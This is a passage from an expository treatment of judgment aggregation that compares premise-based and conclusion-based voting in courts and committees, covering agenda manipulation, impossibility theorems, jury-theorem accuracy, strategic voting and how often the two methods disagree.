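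In the contract case, the choice of premises decides which judge's opinion becomes the court's. If the court votes on the contract and the breach, it adopts Judge 3's. If it votes on the contract and liability instead, perhaps because the judges find it hard to say what counts as a breach, it has to adopt Judge 1's opinion, that there was a contract but no breach, although judges 2 and 3 both think the defendant breached it. If it votes on the breach and liability, it adopts Judge 2's opinion, that there was no valid contract. Judges 1 and 2 would both find the defendant not liable, but their reasons have different consequences for other people. If the defendant has signed the same contract with a hundred more customers, a finding of no breach lets him treat them all as he treated the plaintiff. A finding of no contract may free them from their own obligations under it.

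Not every set of propositions can serve as premises. If the court treated the contract, the breach and liability all as premises and held the law fixed, the paradox would return. List and Pettit require premises to be logically independent, which is slightly stricter than necessary. "The contract was valid" and "the defendant is liable" are not independent, because the law allows no liability without a contract. But every judge who finds liability also finds a contract, so a majority can never accept liability and reject the contract. Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, note that majority voting on premises works for an odd number of voters as long as no three or more premises form a minimally inconsistent set.

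If the contract rule is on the agenda but is not a premise, a court could even keep all three majority findings and reject the rule. A contract, a breach and no liability together imply that the rule is false, although every judge accepts it. Dietrich and Mongin give this as an example of how premise voting can go wrong, but they also note that judges in Britain and the United States do revise their view of the law in light of particular cases, so the idea is less strange than it sounds.

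### Choosing the questions

When a group could use several sets of premises, whoever draws up the agenda can pick the set that gives the result they want. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, describes the chair of a central bank who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise. The chair knows that most members disagree. So he takes inflation off the agenda and asks the board whether the economy will grow, and whether growth implies inflation:

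| | Will the economy grow? | If it grows, will prices rise? | Will prices rise? (not put to the vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | no (2–1) |

The board accepts both new propositions, which commit it to the view that prices will rise. Every member has voted sincerely. The chair may be sincere too, if he believes that inflation is coming.

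An agenda setter can also merge several questions into one, which Slavkovik calls a bundling attack. When the three workers vote on each premise separately, they commit themselves to buying the guard against electrocution. If the chairperson instead asks in a single question whether the guard is both effective and affordable, only worker 2 says yes, and the plan fails. Merging any other two premises also defeats the plan, because only one worker accepts both premises in each pair.

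Dietrich looks for voting rules that protect a group against such tactics. He considers two safeguards. Changing the agenda should never reverse a judgment on a proposition that stays on it, and it should never reverse a view that all the members share, even if the view only follows from their answers. He proves that on almost every agenda, only a dictatorship provides both safeguards, assuming that the group adopts any judgment set that all its members hold. The exceptions are agendas with one or two issues and agendas whose propositions form a scale, such as "prices will rise by at most one per cent", "by at most two" and "by at most three". On a scale, majority voting is safe because it gives the view of the middle member, but the contract, the breach and liability do not form a scale.

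The theorem shows that some combination of votes always gives an agenda setter a chance to influence the outcome, but not that agenda setters often find such chances. The central banker had to predict his colleagues' votes on three questions, and any colleague could have exposed him by asking for a vote on inflation itself.

Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, propose a more modest safeguard. If an agenda consists of unrelated parts, the group should reach the same judgments whether it decides them together or separately. Only some known rules satisfy this condition. A rule that does would prevent a chair from changing a tenure decision by adding a vote on car parking, but it would not help the central bank, whose questions are closely related. The best protection is probably a list of premises fixed before the case arose. That favours premise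 voting in bodies with published criteria, although it gives whoever writes the criteria the power to choose the premises.

### Combining the two procedures

A group that has agreed on its premises might hope to vote on them without ever overruling a verdict that all its members share. Dietrich and Mongin work out when this is possible.

Under one definition, any part of the agenda can serve as the premises, provided that it includes the negation of each proposition in it. A rule follows the premise-based approach if it satisfies independence and unanimity preservation on the premises, and the conclusion-based approach if it satisfies unanimity preservation on the rest of the agenda. The conclusion-based condition is very weak, since a rule can meet it and still overrule all the members but one. If premise voting conflicts even with this condition, it also conflicts with any stronger version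 of conclusion voting.

Whether the two approaches are compatible depends on how the premises, including their negations, are connected. Dietrich and Mongin state four conditions:

- Clash: some minimally inconsistent set of propositions on the agenda contains at least three premises.
- Reversal: some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent if one replaces two of its premises with their negations.
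- Chain: a chain of implications leads from every premise to every other, and each step may use any other propositions on the agenda.
- Settlement: every complete and consistent set of answers to the premises settles everything else on the agenda.

Theorem 1 covers groups of three or more members. If the clash, reversal and chain conditions all hold, the only rules that combine the two approaches and always give complete and consistent judgments are dictatorships on the premises, in which the group always adopts the same member's judgments on them. If any of the three conditions fails, other such rules exist. A group that requires only consistent and deductively closed judgments gets an oligarchy on the premises instead. Theorem 2 adds the settlement condition. If all four conditions hold, the dictator decides the whole agenda, and if any fails, a rule without such a dictator exists.

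The contract case falls on either side of the line, depending on the premises:

| Premises | Contract rule | Clash | Reversal | Chain | Settlement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach | fixed | no | yes | no | yes | compromise possible |
| Contract, breach | on the agenda, not a premise | no | yes | no | no | compromise possible |
| Contract, breach, rule | a premise | yes | yes | yes | yes | dictatorship |
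| Contract, breach, liability | on the agenda, not a premise | yes | yes | yes | yes | dictatorship |

When the law is fixed and the court votes on the contract and the breach, the reversal condition holds because the court cannot consistently find a contract, a breach and no liability, but it can consistently find no contract, no breach and no liability. The clash condition fails because the impossible combination contains only two premises. The chain condition fails because rejecting one premise never leads to accepting the other. Majority voting on the premises therefore never overrules a unanimous verdict. If the rule is also a premise, the impossible combination is a contract, a breach, the rule and no liability. This combination contains three premises, so the clash condition holds.

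Dictatorship is harder to avoid when a group treats all its premises alike. Dietrich and Mongin prove that clash and reversal are enough for dictatorship if a rule is systematic on the premises, meaning that the same function of the votes decides every premise and every negation. The workers' agenda meets both conditions, because a serious danger, an effective guard, a bearable loss and no sacrifice cannot all hold together. So no systematic rule, including majority voting on the premises, can always respect a unanimous verdict from the workers unless it makes one of them a dictator.

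Mongin goes too far in concluding that the democratic weakness of premise voting appears to be irreparable because even a little respect for conclusions leads to an impossibility. By his own analysis, the contract court avoids this impossibility when the law is fixed. The workers can avoid it too, if they make premises harder to accept than to reject.

### Raising the bar for premises

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, had already worked out how far this escape works. The title refers to the Pareto principle, that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the group should too. He assumes that the premises are independent, that the group decides each one using only the votes on it, and that everyone agrees on how the premises determine the decision.

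If a decision requires all of K premises, the group never overrules a unanimous verdict when each premise needs more than 1 − 1/K of the votes. The workers have three premises, so each needs more than two thirds. Each gets exactly two thirds, so none passes and the workers keep their pay rise. If any one premise is enough, the threshold must be low instead. The legislators all want to protect the habitat, each for a different reason, so to uphold their unanimous verdict they would have to accept a reason that only a third of them support.

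When strengths can make up for weaknesses, voting on each criterion separately can overturn a unanimous decision, whatever vote thresholds are used. Suppose six reviewers fund any project that meets at least two of four criteria, A, B, C and D. If three reviewers think a project meets only A and the other three think it meets only B, all six want to reject it, so at least one of A and B must need four or more votes to pass. Now suppose all six think a project meets A, while two think it also meets B, two C and two D. All six want to fund it, so B, C or D must pass with two votes. No single threshold meets both requirements. Different thresholds don't help, because the second case could arise with any criterion in place of A, so at least two criteria must pass with two votes. If the reviewers split evenly between those two, both pass and the project is funded, though all six want to reject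 it.

Nehring proves more generally that if there are at least five premises, and none is necessary or sufficient for the decision, then every rule that decides the premises separately will overrule a unanimous group in some case, unless it is a dictatorship. Many committees judge people by roughly this kind of standard. Nehring's example is a tenure standard under which excellent teaching can make up for a narrow research record.

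Thresholds work for decisions built up one premise at a time with "and" or "or", but they may have to be extreme. In one of Nehring's examples with six premises, some criteria need a majority of at least nine tenths to accept or reject them. Five sixths would be enough if the decision simply required all six premises.

Delegating premises to experts can cause the same conflict. Suppose a group adopts a plan only if it is feasible and legal, and lets an engineer decide feasibility and a lawyer decide legality. The engineer thinks the plan is feasible but illegal, and the lawyer thinks it is legal but not feasible. Both oppose the plan, yet the group adopts it. Building on an example by Dietrich and List, Nehring proves that such conflicts are possible whenever two premises have entirely separate experts. Siding with the premises may seem right here, since the group had no reason to want the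 engineer's opinion on the law.

A group can always respect unanimity if it stops deciding the premises separately. Nehring's maxmin rule selects the consistent judgment set whose least popular judgment has the most support. He illustrates a drawback with seven judges in a case where damages require both a duty of care and negligence. They vote four to three that there was no duty, four to three that there was negligence, and five to two against damages. If two judges who had denied both duty and negligence then accept that there was a duty, the majority judgments become inconsistent, and the maxmin rule gives up the one with the narrowest majority, the finding of negligence. The court now finds that the defendant was not negligent, although no judge has changed her mind about negligence. Nehring considers this a mere rationalisation of the verdict and quite problematic in a court.

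### Whose decision it is

Nehring thinks a group should respect a unanimous verdict when its members are deciding for themselves, but not necessarily when they share responsibility for someone else. He imagines two people considering an investment that repays ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One thinks the first event is 90 per cent likely and the second 10 per cent. The other thinks the reverse. Each puts the chance of success at 9 per cent and would refuse. But if they average their estimates for each event, they get 50 per cent for both, and a 25 per cent chance of success.

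If the two are investing their own money, Nehring says they should refuse, because neither expects to profit. If they are trustees investing for a child, he argues that their preferences no longer matter in themselves and their estimates serve only as information, so investing could be right. He concedes that this is close to a paradox, since either of them would be right to refuse as sole trustee.

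The trustee argument for why a court might overrule a unanimous panel depends on how the group combines its members' estimates. If the trustees use the geometric mean, each event comes out at 30 per cent and success at 9 per cent, so they refuse after all. Nehring notes the possible objection that this formula treats an event and its failure to happen differently. Still, a child's trustees would need a good reason to prefer one formula to another before making an investment that neither of them believed in.

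Compromise is therefore most attractive to groups that decide for themselves, but it is often hardest for them to achieve. A few workers with a simple list of requirements can raise their thresholds. A cooperative that weighs many considerations must give up either separate votes on the premises or the guarantee that it will never overrule all its members.

### When members disagree about the rule

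Members may also disagree about how the premises bear on the conclusion. Suppose the contract court votes on the rule as well, and Judge 3 has a different view of the law:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Rule correct? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | no (3–0) |

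Judge 3 accepts the contract and the breach but thinks another question matters, such as whether a flood made it impossible to deliver the goods. All three judges would find for the defendant, but if the court follows its votes on the premises, including the rule, it has to make him pay.

Mongin thinks that the usual logical formula for the contract rule misrepresents a judge who rejects the rule because she worries about floods. In ordinary propositional logic, she cannot also say that there was no contract and that the defendant owes nothing, although she could sensibly say both. Mongin prefers a conditional logic, in which the rule concerns what would follow if there were a contract and a breach. Rejecting it then implies nothing about a case where there was no contract. The chain condition fails, and the court no longer needs a dictator.

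This does not fix majority voting. The clash and reversal conditions still hold, and for the three judges in the table, the votes on the premises still overrule the votes on the conclusion. It also means that a court that rejects the rule may have no verdict, since the judges can know that one rule is wrong without knowing which rule is right.

The court could leave the rule out of the vote. Mongin thinks this is usually the best model, because judges do not normally vote on legal doctrine. But appeal courts exist partly to settle what the law is, and their judges do disagree about that.

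Some groups have no common rule for drawing a conclusion from the premises. Each member of a hiring committee, for example, may weigh experience against talent differently. Michael Miller models groups whose members can reason by different methods and finds that the dilemma remains. Only a type of unanimity rule guarantees that the group's decision is consistent with its reasons, and only for a small class of reasoning methods. The committee can still vote on each candidate's experience and talent, but it needs a rule for turning those votes into an appointment, and if it chooses that rule after seeing the votes, it is in effect choosing the candidate.

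## Which method is more often right

Some questions that groups vote on have correct answers. A contract is either valid or not, and a guard against electrocution either works or doesn't. For such questions, a group can choose the procedure that leads to the correct verdict more often, which is usually premise voting. But conclusion voting can do better in small groups whose members are only a little better than chance, and a court of three judges may be such a group.

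### The jury theorem

Most work on this question starts from a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, at least three, decide by majority whether a proposition is true. Suppose also that each voter has the same probability p of being right, called the voters' competence, and that this probability does not depend on whether the others are right. If p is more than one half but less than 1, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

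With n voters, the probability that exactly k of them are right is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. The probability that the majority is right, M(p), is the sum of these probabilities for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n. If competence is 60 per cent, M(p) is about 65 per cent with three voters, 75 per cent with eleven and 98 per cent with 101. In a large group, close to 60 per cent of the members will be right, so there is little chance that fewer than half are.

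### Two premises and a conclusion

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz apply the theorem to a dean who consults n members of a department about a candidate. The candidate deserves tenure only if both her teaching and her research are good enough. Each member judges each premise correctly with probability p, whether the premise is true or false. Each premise has a prior probability q of being true. The two premises are independent, and so are all the members' judgments. Members who vote on tenure itself vote yes if they accept both premises.

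Write m for M(p), the probability that a majority judges a given premise correctly. The probability of a correct verdict then depends on which premises are true:

| True premises | How likely | Premise voting is right | Conclusion voting is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | q² | m² | M(p²) |
| Exactly one | 2q(1 − q) | 1 − m(1 − m) | M(1 − p(1 − p)) |
| Neither | (1 − q)² | 1 − (1 − m)² | M(1 − (1 − p)²) |

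When the candidate is a good teacher but a weak researcher, premise voting gives her tenure only if the department judges her teaching correctly and her research wrongly, which has probability m(1 − m). Likewise, a single member votes for her tenure with probability p(1 − p). Each procedure's overall accuracy is the average of its three entries, weighted by how likely each row is.

These formulas count a correct verdict however the group reached it. Bovens and Rabinowicz also ask how often a group is correct for the right reasons, meaning that it also judges both premises correctly. Under premise voting this probability is m². Conclusion voting produces no group judgment on the premises, so they instead require a majority of members who each judge both premises correctly. Each member does this with probability p², so the group's probability is M(p²). Neither probability depends on which premises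 are true.

By this standard, premise voting always does at least as well as conclusion voting. If a majority of members judge both premises correctly, those members form a correct majority on both teaching and research, so premise voting also succeeds. The reverse does not hold, because the correct majorities on the two premises may consist of different people. If the defendant in the contract case really was liable, two of the three judges were right about the contract and two were right about the breach, but only the one who accepted both premises was right about both. Bovens and Rabinowicz call premise voting "universally superior" on this measure in *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006), the full version of the paper.

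The measure somewhat favours premise voting, since it counts a court as having the right reasons even when only one of its judges has them. That seems fair if the court publishes its findings and people rely on each of them separately. The reasons matter less if the group only has to act. Bovens and Rabinowicz also mention reliabilists, who think knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable method. On that view, a group sometimes knows more if it votes on conclusions, because its verdicts are then more reliable.

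### Why size reverses the result

Suppose members judge each premise correctly 60 per cent of the time and each premise is as likely to be true as false. The formulas then give these chances of a correct verdict:

| True premises | Premise voting, 3 voters | Conclusion voting, 3 voters | Premise voting, 101 voters | Conclusion voting, 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 42% | 30% | 96% | 0.2% |
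| Exactly one | 77% | 85% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Neither | 88% | 93% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Overall | 71% | 73% | 98% | 75% |

Conclusion voting is good at turning down candidates who don't deserve tenure, because a member can reach the right verdict even after misjudging a premise. If the candidate is a good teacher but a weak researcher, a member who misjudges her teaching votes against her whatever they think of her research. A member votes for her only after judging her teaching correctly and her research wrongly. Members judge each premise correctly only 60 per cent of the time, so this happens 24 per cent of the time, and the other 76 per cent of individual votes are correct.

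If the candidate deserves tenure, a member must get both premises right to vote for her, and the probability of that is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent. A majority vote magnifies the tendency of the individual votes. In a department of 101, the majority is almost certain to be right when each member has a 76 per cent chance of voting correctly, and almost certain to be wrong when each has a 36 per cent chance. The department therefore rejects nearly every candidate, deserving or not, and is right 75 per cent of the time only because three quarters of the candidates don't deserve tenure. Voting on the premises instead magnifies each member's 60 per cent chance of judging a premise correctly, so the department gets nearly every premise right.

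Under conclusion voting, a majority of a large group is likely to accept a true conclusion only if each voter is more likely than not to accept it. This requires p² to be more than one half, so p must exceed √0.5, or about 70.7 per cent.

By the same formulas, for groups between these two sizes, conclusion voting is more accurate up to nine voters and premise voting becomes more accurate at eleven. With eleven voters, conclusion voting is right just under 78 per cent of the time, and its accuracy then falls back towards 75 per cent as the group grows. With three voters, both procedures are less accurate than rejecting every candidate without a vote, which would be right 75 per cent of the time.

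Which method is more accurate also depends on q, the probability that a premise is true, which is higher where standards are more lenient. With three voters of 60 per cent competence, conclusion voting is more accurate when q is below about 62 per cent. With 101 voters, it is more accurate only when q is below about 5 per cent. Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that premise voting is usually better, but that conclusion voting does comparatively better when the group is small, its members are less competent or few conclusions are true.

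### True conclusions and false ones

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, gives a simpler proof of part of this. When a conclusion requires every premise to be true, premise voting accepts the conclusion whenever conclusion voting does. Premise voting is therefore at least as accurate if the conclusion is true, and conclusion voting is at least as accurate if it is false, whatever the members' competence.

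List also extends the model to any number of premises. With k premises, a large group voting on the conclusion recognises a true conclusion only if its members' competence exceeds the kth root of one half. The threshold is about 79 per cent for the three workers' decision about the electrical guard, and about 93 per cent for a decision with ten requirements. Premise voting requires only that competence exceed 50 per cent on each premise. If members are better at some premises than others, conclusion voting requires the product of their competences on the premises to exceed one half.

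The comparison reverses when any one reason is enough for the conclusion. In the criminal appeal with two possible grounds for reversal, conclusion voting is more accurate if the trial was defective, and issue voting is more accurate if it was sound. Suppose the trial was sound and the judges have 60 per cent competence. Each judge rejects both grounds only 36 per cent of the time, so on average 64 per cent of the votes are for reversal. A very large panel that voted on outcomes would therefore order a retrial in almost every case. The problem is less severe on real appeal panels because they are small, but the same effect makes Rogers's execution example less one-sided than it looks. Eight of nine justices think the Constitution forbids the execution, but a justice is more likely to accept a mistaken objection when there are two to consider than when there is only one.

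Miyashita (2021), in *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice*, proves that one procedure always leans the same way only when the conclusion requires all the premises or any one of them. Conclusion voting is also less likely to fail under other standards. Suppose a candidate must meet any two of three criteria. A member who judges each criterion correctly 60 per cent of the time then reaches the right verdict at least 55 per cent of the time, whichever criteria the candidate meets. A large group voting on the conclusion will therefore nearly always be right. Conclusion voting is weak when the standard is so demanding, or so easy to meet, that a typical member is usually wrong about some candidates.

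### How much weight the conclusion should have

A group can also give some weight to votes on both the premises and the conclusion. In *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009) study a family of distance-based rules in which a disagreement about the conclusion counts t times as much as a disagreement about a premise. The rule is premise voting when t is 0 and the ordinary distance-based rule when t is 1, and it becomes conclusion voting as t grows without limit.

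They prove that a large group recognises a true conclusion only if its members' competence exceeds 50 per cent under premise voting, about 61.8 per cent under the ordinary distance-based rule and about 70.7 per cent under conclusion voting. At 60 per cent competence, when both premises are true, a large group accepts each premise by about 60 votes to 40 but rejects the conclusion by about 64 to 36. The ordinary rule overrules the narrower majority, so it rejects a true premise. Below its threshold, each rule comes to reject every conclusion as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 1 − q².

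Hartmann and colleagues also compare these rules with an ideal decision-maker who knows p and q and uses the members' votes to update the probability of the conclusion. With eleven members and q at 0.7, premise voting comes very close to this ideal, even though it ignores the size of each majority.

In small groups, however, the size of the majorities matters a lot. Suppose that in the contract case each premise was as likely to be true as false before the judges voted. Two judges accept the contract and one rejects it, so two opposing votes cancel and the court is left with the evidence of one judge. The probability that the contract was valid is therefore p. The same is true of the breach, so the probability that the defendant is liable is p², which is more than one half only if p is more than 70.7 per cent. With less competent judges, the court is more likely to be right if it follows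 the majority verdict and finds for the defendant.

Hartmann and colleagues give an example with larger majorities. A city council of seven is deciding whether to build a new harbour, which requires both enough demand and no serious harm to the marine reserve. Three members accept both premises, two accept only the first and two accept only the second. Each premise passes by five votes to two, but four members oppose the harbour. If the members' competence is 60 per cent and q is one half, a lead of three votes makes each premise about 77 per cent likely, and the chance that both are true is about 60 per cent. So the council should build, while the contract court, with judges of the same competence, should find for the defendant.

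A rule could take account of this by requiring larger majorities on the premises, or by considering the sizes of the majorities together. Bovens and Rabinowicz consider a "sophisticated" variant of the second kind in *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decision* (2004). Such a rule can do little for very small groups. With three members of 60 per cent competence and q at one half, the ideal decision-maker would accept the conclusion only if both premises passed unanimously, and would be right 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for rejecting every case.

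So far, both kinds of error have counted equally. But courts treat a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal, and a city that wrongly builds a harbour cannot easily undo it. Hartmann and colleagues therefore count a wrong yes as one and a half times, and then twice, as bad as a wrong no, in a group of eleven with p and q both at 0.7. Premise voting remains the best of their rules, but these weights are fairly small. In this example, premise voting wrongly accepts the conclusion in about 3 per cent of all cases and wrongly rejects it in 7 per cent, compared with 0.6 and 26 per cent for conclusion voting. Conclusion voting therefore becomes preferable once a wrong yes is about seven and a half times as bad as a wrong no. Someone who would rather acquit ten guilty people than convict one innocent person should want this group to vote on the conclusion.

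*The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares both procedures with a third that lies between them, using ROC analysis, which measures the rates of false positives and false negatives separately. This seems the right approach for courts and safety panels, where the rate of each error matters more than overall accuracy.

### Voters who think about each other's votes

All of these models assume that members vote as they judge. But even members who only want the group to be right may have a reason to vote against their own judgment. With a majority vote, one person's vote changes the result only if the others are tied, so a strategic member considers what would be true if the others were tied. Bozbay (2015), in *Truth-tracking judgment aggregation over interconnected issues*, credits this observation to Austen-Smith and Banks, who made it in 1996 about votes on a single question.

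The effect can be large when members vote on the conclusion. Suppose that everyone in the department of 101 votes sincerely on tenure. On average, 36 per cent vote yes if the candidate deserves it and 24 per cent if she falls short on one criterion. A 50–50 tie among the other 100 members is very unlikely in both cases, but it is more than 100,000 times more likely if she deserves tenure. So a member who thinks that her teaching and research are both weak should still vote yes, because the member's vote matters only in a tie, and in a tie she almost certainly deserves tenure.

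If everyone reasoned like this, everyone would vote yes and a tie would no longer be evidence. Economists therefore look for an equilibrium, in which no member can do better by changing strategy alone. De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, compare the equilibria of the two procedures when all members want the correct decision and agree on how it depends on the premises.

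They prove that, for any group size, premise voting can do at least as well as conclusion voting. This holds for any logical connection between premises and conclusion, and for any voting threshold above one half but short of unanimity. In the proof, members use their premise ballots as a code. Those who would have voted yes on the conclusion all mark the same combination of premises that implies yes, and those who would have voted no all mark the same combination that implies no. The group then decides exactly as it would have by conclusion voting, and no member has a reason to deviate.

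In one example, premise voting does strictly better. Three people must approve a proposal if it meets at least two of three criteria. When it meets exactly the first and third, each person has an even chance of noticing both and otherwise notices only one. In every other case, they all see the truth. If they vote on the proposal, someone who notices only one of these criteria can't tell whether the other is unmet or they overlooked it, and even the best strategy gives the wrong decision 17.2 per cent of the time. If they vote honestly on each criterion, the group can combine what different members noticed, which lowers the error rate to 12.5 per cent.

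In large groups, though, de Clippel and Eliaz find that the advantage of premise voting almost always disappears, because members who vote on the conclusion can correct for that method's bias towards no. For example, members of the department could vote yes if they accept both premises, and otherwise vote yes one time in four. On average, 52 per cent would then vote yes if the candidate deserved tenure, and at most 43 per cent if she didn't. With enough members, the department would nearly always be right. With 101, it would be right about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if members voted sincerely on the conclusion and 98 per cent if they voted sincerely on the premises.

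This weakens the case against conclusion voting less than it seems to, because the members of a real department would have to know roughly how competent they all were, and some would have to vote at random for a candidate they thought undeserving. Members of most committees seem more likely to vote sincerely, and a court's duty to explain its decisions requires its judges to do so. The guarantee for premise voting has a similar weakness. If members mark the premises only to signal yes or no on the conclusion, their verdict may be accurate, but the group's published reasons are worthless.

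A better rule would make honest voting the best strategy. Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014), in *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, look for rules that do this and also use all the information members have. They find that in some cases, but not all, the group should use a quota rule, which sets the share of yes votes each premise needs. That share may have to differ from one half. Suppose members notice evidence for a premise 40 per cent of the time if it is true and 10 per cent of the time if it is false. A majority vote would reject true premises, but in a large group a quota of one quarter would almost always give the right answer. De Clippel and Eliaz object that whoever sets the quotas has to know such figures precisely and change the quotas whenever the figures change.

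### What the results depend on

The jury theorem assumes that voters' errors are independent, but colleagues who discuss a case or read the same file are not fully independent. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that the theorem still holds if the influence of opinion leaders is not too great. But if each of the 101 members copies one of three leaders, and no leader has more than 50 votes, the group is only as accurate as three voters, and conclusion voting is again the more accurate procedure. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that there is a basic tension between the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence. Discussion, for example, can improve each member's judgment while making it more likely that they all make the same mistake.

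The gap between the procedures also depends on whether each member's judgments of different premises are independent. List considers the opposite extreme, in which a member who is right about one premise is always right about the other. The two procedures then always agree, and the jury theorem applies directly to votes on the conclusion. Between these extremes, conclusion voting in a large group recognises true conclusions once each member gets both premises right more than 50 per cent of the time. With 60 per cent competence on each premise, that figure ranges from 36 per cent if the judgments are independent to 60 per cent if they always go together. A judge who misreads the main document may well get both the contract and the breach wrong, so assuming independence probably exaggerates the problem for courts.

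The assumption of equal competence is less important. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that the jury theorem still holds if members differ in competence, provided that the average is above one half. But a group that knows which members are more competent should use that knowledge. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, consider members who can judge either one premise carefully or both less carefully. In their example, a committee will hire Alice only if two of her papers are both excellent. Professor 1 reads only the first paper and thinks it is excellent. Professors 2 and 3 read both, and think that the second is excellent but the first is not.

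Terzopoulou and Endriss propose a weighted majority vote on each premise, giving a member with accuracy a the weight log(a/(1 − a)). If professors 2 and 3 are each right 60 per cent of the time, professor 1 outweighs the two combined once her accuracy on the paper she read exceeds about 69 per cent, and Alice gets the job. Under this rule, members who want the group to be right have no reason to misreport their judgments.

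The rule has been presented as the most accurate of all, but it is the most accurate only among rules that decide each premise separately. If each of the three professors judges each paper correctly 60 per cent of the time, the rule is the same as premise voting, which reaches the right conclusion 71 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for conclusion voting.

Finally, the premises have to be separate questions. Hartmann and colleagues find that little changes when the truth of one premise makes the other more or less likely. The effect is greater if some combinations of answers are impossible. Bozbay's example is a European Commission panel that will fund a candidate country only if the country has met political criteria and its economy is unstable. The example assumes that a country that hasn't met the criteria must have an unstable economy. A member may still have evidence that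 the criteria are unmet and that the economy is stable, but can't vote for both, so the information is lost. Bozbay proves that if members want both answers to be right, no rule makes honest voting use all their information. If they care only about the funding decision, such a rule exists only in rare cases, and then it accepts both propositions only when every member does.

Even when the premises are independent, a group may be able to choose between voting on simple propositions and voting on compound ones. Bovens and Rabinowicz imagine a conclusion that requires both "A or B" and "C or D". Majorities reject each of A, B, C and D, yet majorities accept "A or B" and "C or D", because different members accept different alternatives. The group therefore rejects the conclusion if it votes on the four simple propositions and accepts it if it votes on the two compound ones. Hartmann and colleagues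 advise groups to split complex questions into smaller ones where possible, but this helps only if members can judge the smaller questions well. For example, someone may be able to tell that a bridge is unsafe without being able to say which part is likely to fail.

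## How often the methods disagree, and how voters can exploit it

The choice between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion matters only when the two give opposite verdicts. How often that happens depends on how members' views are distributed. Few groups publish enough detail to measure the frequency, so most estimates come from probability models.

### What the models predict

Suppose that each member accepts each premise with the same probability, and that all these judgments are independent. List shows that if this probability is between 0.5 and √0.5 (about 0.71), the chance that the two procedures disagree approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. The upper limit is the same as in the results on accuracy. Within this range, on average, more than half the members accept each premise but fewer than half accept both. At a probability of 0.6, the procedures disagree about 12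 per cent of the time in a group of three, 40 per cent in a group of eleven and 96 per cent in a group of 101.

The range of acceptance rates at which the methods disagree widens with more premises, reaching up to 0.79 for three and 0.84 for four. For conclusions that need only one reason, the range lies below one half. If each of three reasons for a national park appeals to a third of the legislators, independently of the others, about 70 per cent will accept at least one. A large legislature will then almost certainly support the park and reject every reason for it. However, when a conclusion requires two premises and members are more likely than not to reject one of them, both procedures reject the conclusion.

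List also gives two averages that do not depend on a particular probability. One counts every possible profile once. A court of three has 64 profiles, and the procedures disagree in the six (about 9 per cent) where one judge accepts both premises, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. As the group grows, the figure approaches 25 per cent. Counting profiles equally makes each member equally likely to hold any of the four consistent views. Each premise then passes half the time, independently of the other, so both pass a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of the members accept both, so in a large group the conclusion almost never passes a direct vote.

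The other average treats every way of distributing probability over the four views as equally likely. Both premises still pass in a quarter of cases, because swapping "yes" and "no" on a premise changes nothing in the model, which makes the four combinations of results equally likely. But now more than half the members sometimes accept both premises, and then the conclusion passes too. To see how often this happens, picture the four probabilities as the pieces of a stick cut at three random points, with the first piece as the probability of accepting both premises. That piece is longer than half the stick only if all three cuts fall in the other half, which has probability ½ × ½ × ½, or one eighth. The procedures disagree in the remaining cases where both premises pass, which make up a quarter minus an eighth, or 12.5 per cent, of all cases.

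List compares these figures with the best-known voting paradox, Condorcet's majority cycle:

| In a large group | Premise and conclusion votes disagree | Majority cycle over three options |
|---|---|---|
| Every profile equally likely | 25% | 8.8% |
| Every probability distribution equally likely | 12.5% | 6.25% |

List concludes that the discursive dilemma deserves to be taken as seriously as cycles, while admitting that the figures do not prove it common. They average over situations that differ enormously, as these calculations from List's earlier paper on complex decisions show:

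| Chance of accepting both / first only / second only / neither | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members | 1,501 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 26 / 25 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 24% | 34% | 61% |
| 24 / 27 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 21% | 24% | 17% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 | 22% | 62% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 | 13% | 30% | 16% | 0.01% |

As the group grows, disagreement becomes certain in the second row, where each premise has 51 per cent support, and disappears in the third, where the second premise has only 49 per cent. This difference matters in an electorate but hardly at all in a court. For a panel of three, the probability of disagreement is between 9 and 13 per cent in four of the five rows, which seems a better rough guide to small committees than any of the limits.

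Cycles behave differently, because most small departures from an even split make them vanish in a large electorate. Only a rather special pattern of preferences sustains them. List thinks this fits the evidence, since researchers have found few real cycles. By contrast, a study of three environmental propositions on the 1990 California ballot found that fewer than 6 per cent of the sampled voters had chosen the winning combination, which was to accept two and reject the third. If another decision had depended on that exact combination, voters would presumably have rejected it. But no such decision was on the ballot, so this is evidence of the kind of disagreement that can produce a dilemma, not of an actual dilemma.

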